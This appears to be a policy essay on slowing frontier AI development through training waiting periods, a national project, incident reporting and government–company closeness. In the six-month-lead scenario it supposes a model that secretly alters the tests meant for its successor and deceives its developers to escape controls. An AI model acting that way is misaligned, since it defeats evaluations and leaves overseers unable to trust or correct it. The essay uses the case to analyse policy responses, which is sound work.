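Under a waiting period, the company finishes training a new model, then keeps it out of research on more capable AI for a fixed number of days while people study it. The rule limits only that use of the model and doesn't require anyone to measure how dangerous the model is.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, generously in his view, that after recursive self-improvement takes off, Claude will need six more generations to reach the critical level of capability. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 12 weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei suggested for a law, would total roughly 12 to 18 months, which is within the range of extra time that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the danger. These totals are upper limits, because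 other research would continue during the waits.

The details could weaken the waiting period further. Anthropic's version starts after training, so the wording seems to let a company use an unfinished model before then. The company also decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as improving capabilities, though much safety research also improves capabilities. But embedded evaluators could check the usage logs fairly easily, which makes a waiting period one of the few limits on the speed of AI development that could be enforced now.

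### A national or joint project

If several companies merged their frontier work, or the government took it over, the combined organisation could pause without an American rival overtaking it. It could also put all its best safety researchers on the same problem. A merger would need antitrust approval, and a takeover would probably need a new law. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so without authorisation from Congress.

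Government ownership of AI development gives a government control over the pace but no reason to slow down. From 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission controlled American bomb production, and the government used that control to build thousands of warheads. A national AI project would also look to China like the start of a crash programme. Such a project makes sense for safety mainly if the government has already decided to restrain itself, in which case it could regulate private companies instead.

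### A company with a six-month lead

Suppose a company is six months ahead of its rivals and finds that its newest model has been secretly altering the tests meant for its successor. Its engineers expect that finding the cause and retraining the model will take nine months. These numbers are invented, and the lead is generous, since Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (reported in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

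The company should first stop using the model for research and preserve the logs. It should then tell its board and embedded evaluators, who can replicate the finding. California's law probably requires a report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, because the law covers models that deceive their developers to escape controls in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. If people are in imminent danger, the company has 24 hours to report. It should also tell the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and at least one other federal office, and bring the evaluators' confirmation. Without that confirmation, officials might suspect that the company had run into delays and wanted its rivals held back too.

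A leading company that finds a flaw in its model can tell its rivals about it and share the test that revealed it. If they find the same flaw in their own models, each can decide separately to slow down. The companies can also write jointly to the government to ask for a temporary limit or a supervised agreement, but they can't agree among themselves on how long everyone will wait.

The company's loss depends on how fast its rivals move during the nine months. If the company makes no progress in that time, the results are as follows.

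| What rivals do | Their progress in nine months | The company's position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Continue at full speed | 9 months | 3 months behind |
| Drop to half speed at once | 4.5 months | 1.5 months ahead |
| Drop to half speed after three months | 6 months | Level |
| Drop to half speed after five months | 7 months | 1 month behind |

The government therefore has three months to bind the company's rivals to a slowdown before the company loses its lead. In 2020, FEMA's agreement came five months after a national emergency was declared, even though everyone could see the danger. A company that expects to need such an agreement should ask officials to draft it before anything goes wrong, with the measure and the evaluators already chosen.

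The company could limit the damage by selling its older models and continuing research with them. It would still lose customers, and perhaps staff who want to work at the frontier. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", and this delay would be more than six times as long. Few boards would accept a delay that long without some prospect that the government will act.

### The dangers of closeness

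A government that depends on one company for its experts, tests and draft laws may end up with rules that suit that company. Both sides can guard against this. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess, and OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. The government also needs its own technical staff, paid well enough to stay. Dependence can compromise the company too, because it will hesitate to criticise officials if it needs their goodwill to release its next model.

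Secrecy would make mistakes harder to find, as it did with General Groves's estimate of the Soviet bomb. Officials might classify evidence of an alignment failure because it also reveals what the model can do, and other developers would then not know to look for the same failure. A company could ask the government to agree in advance to a rule that evaluators may publish the existence and general nature of a failure even when the details stay secret.

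Military use is hard to separate from safety work. The officials who understand dangerous capabilities best often work in defence and intelligence, and a model that helps them find weaknesses in American networks can also help them find weaknesses in foreign ones. A slowdown law that exempted military projects would leave the most secretive developer free to race. But a company that insists on limits to military use may lose the government's cooperation, as Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department showed.

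Concentrated power is the most serious of these dangers. If only one or two organisations are allowed to build the most capable systems, whoever directs those organisations gains an advantage over everyone else. Leaders have usually needed large numbers of people to carry out their orders, and some of those people could refuse. A president or chief executive with enough capable AI would need far fewer people. The same law that limits private developers should therefore limit what officials can do with the systems, require records of that use, and give Congress, the courts and outside evaluators access to the records.
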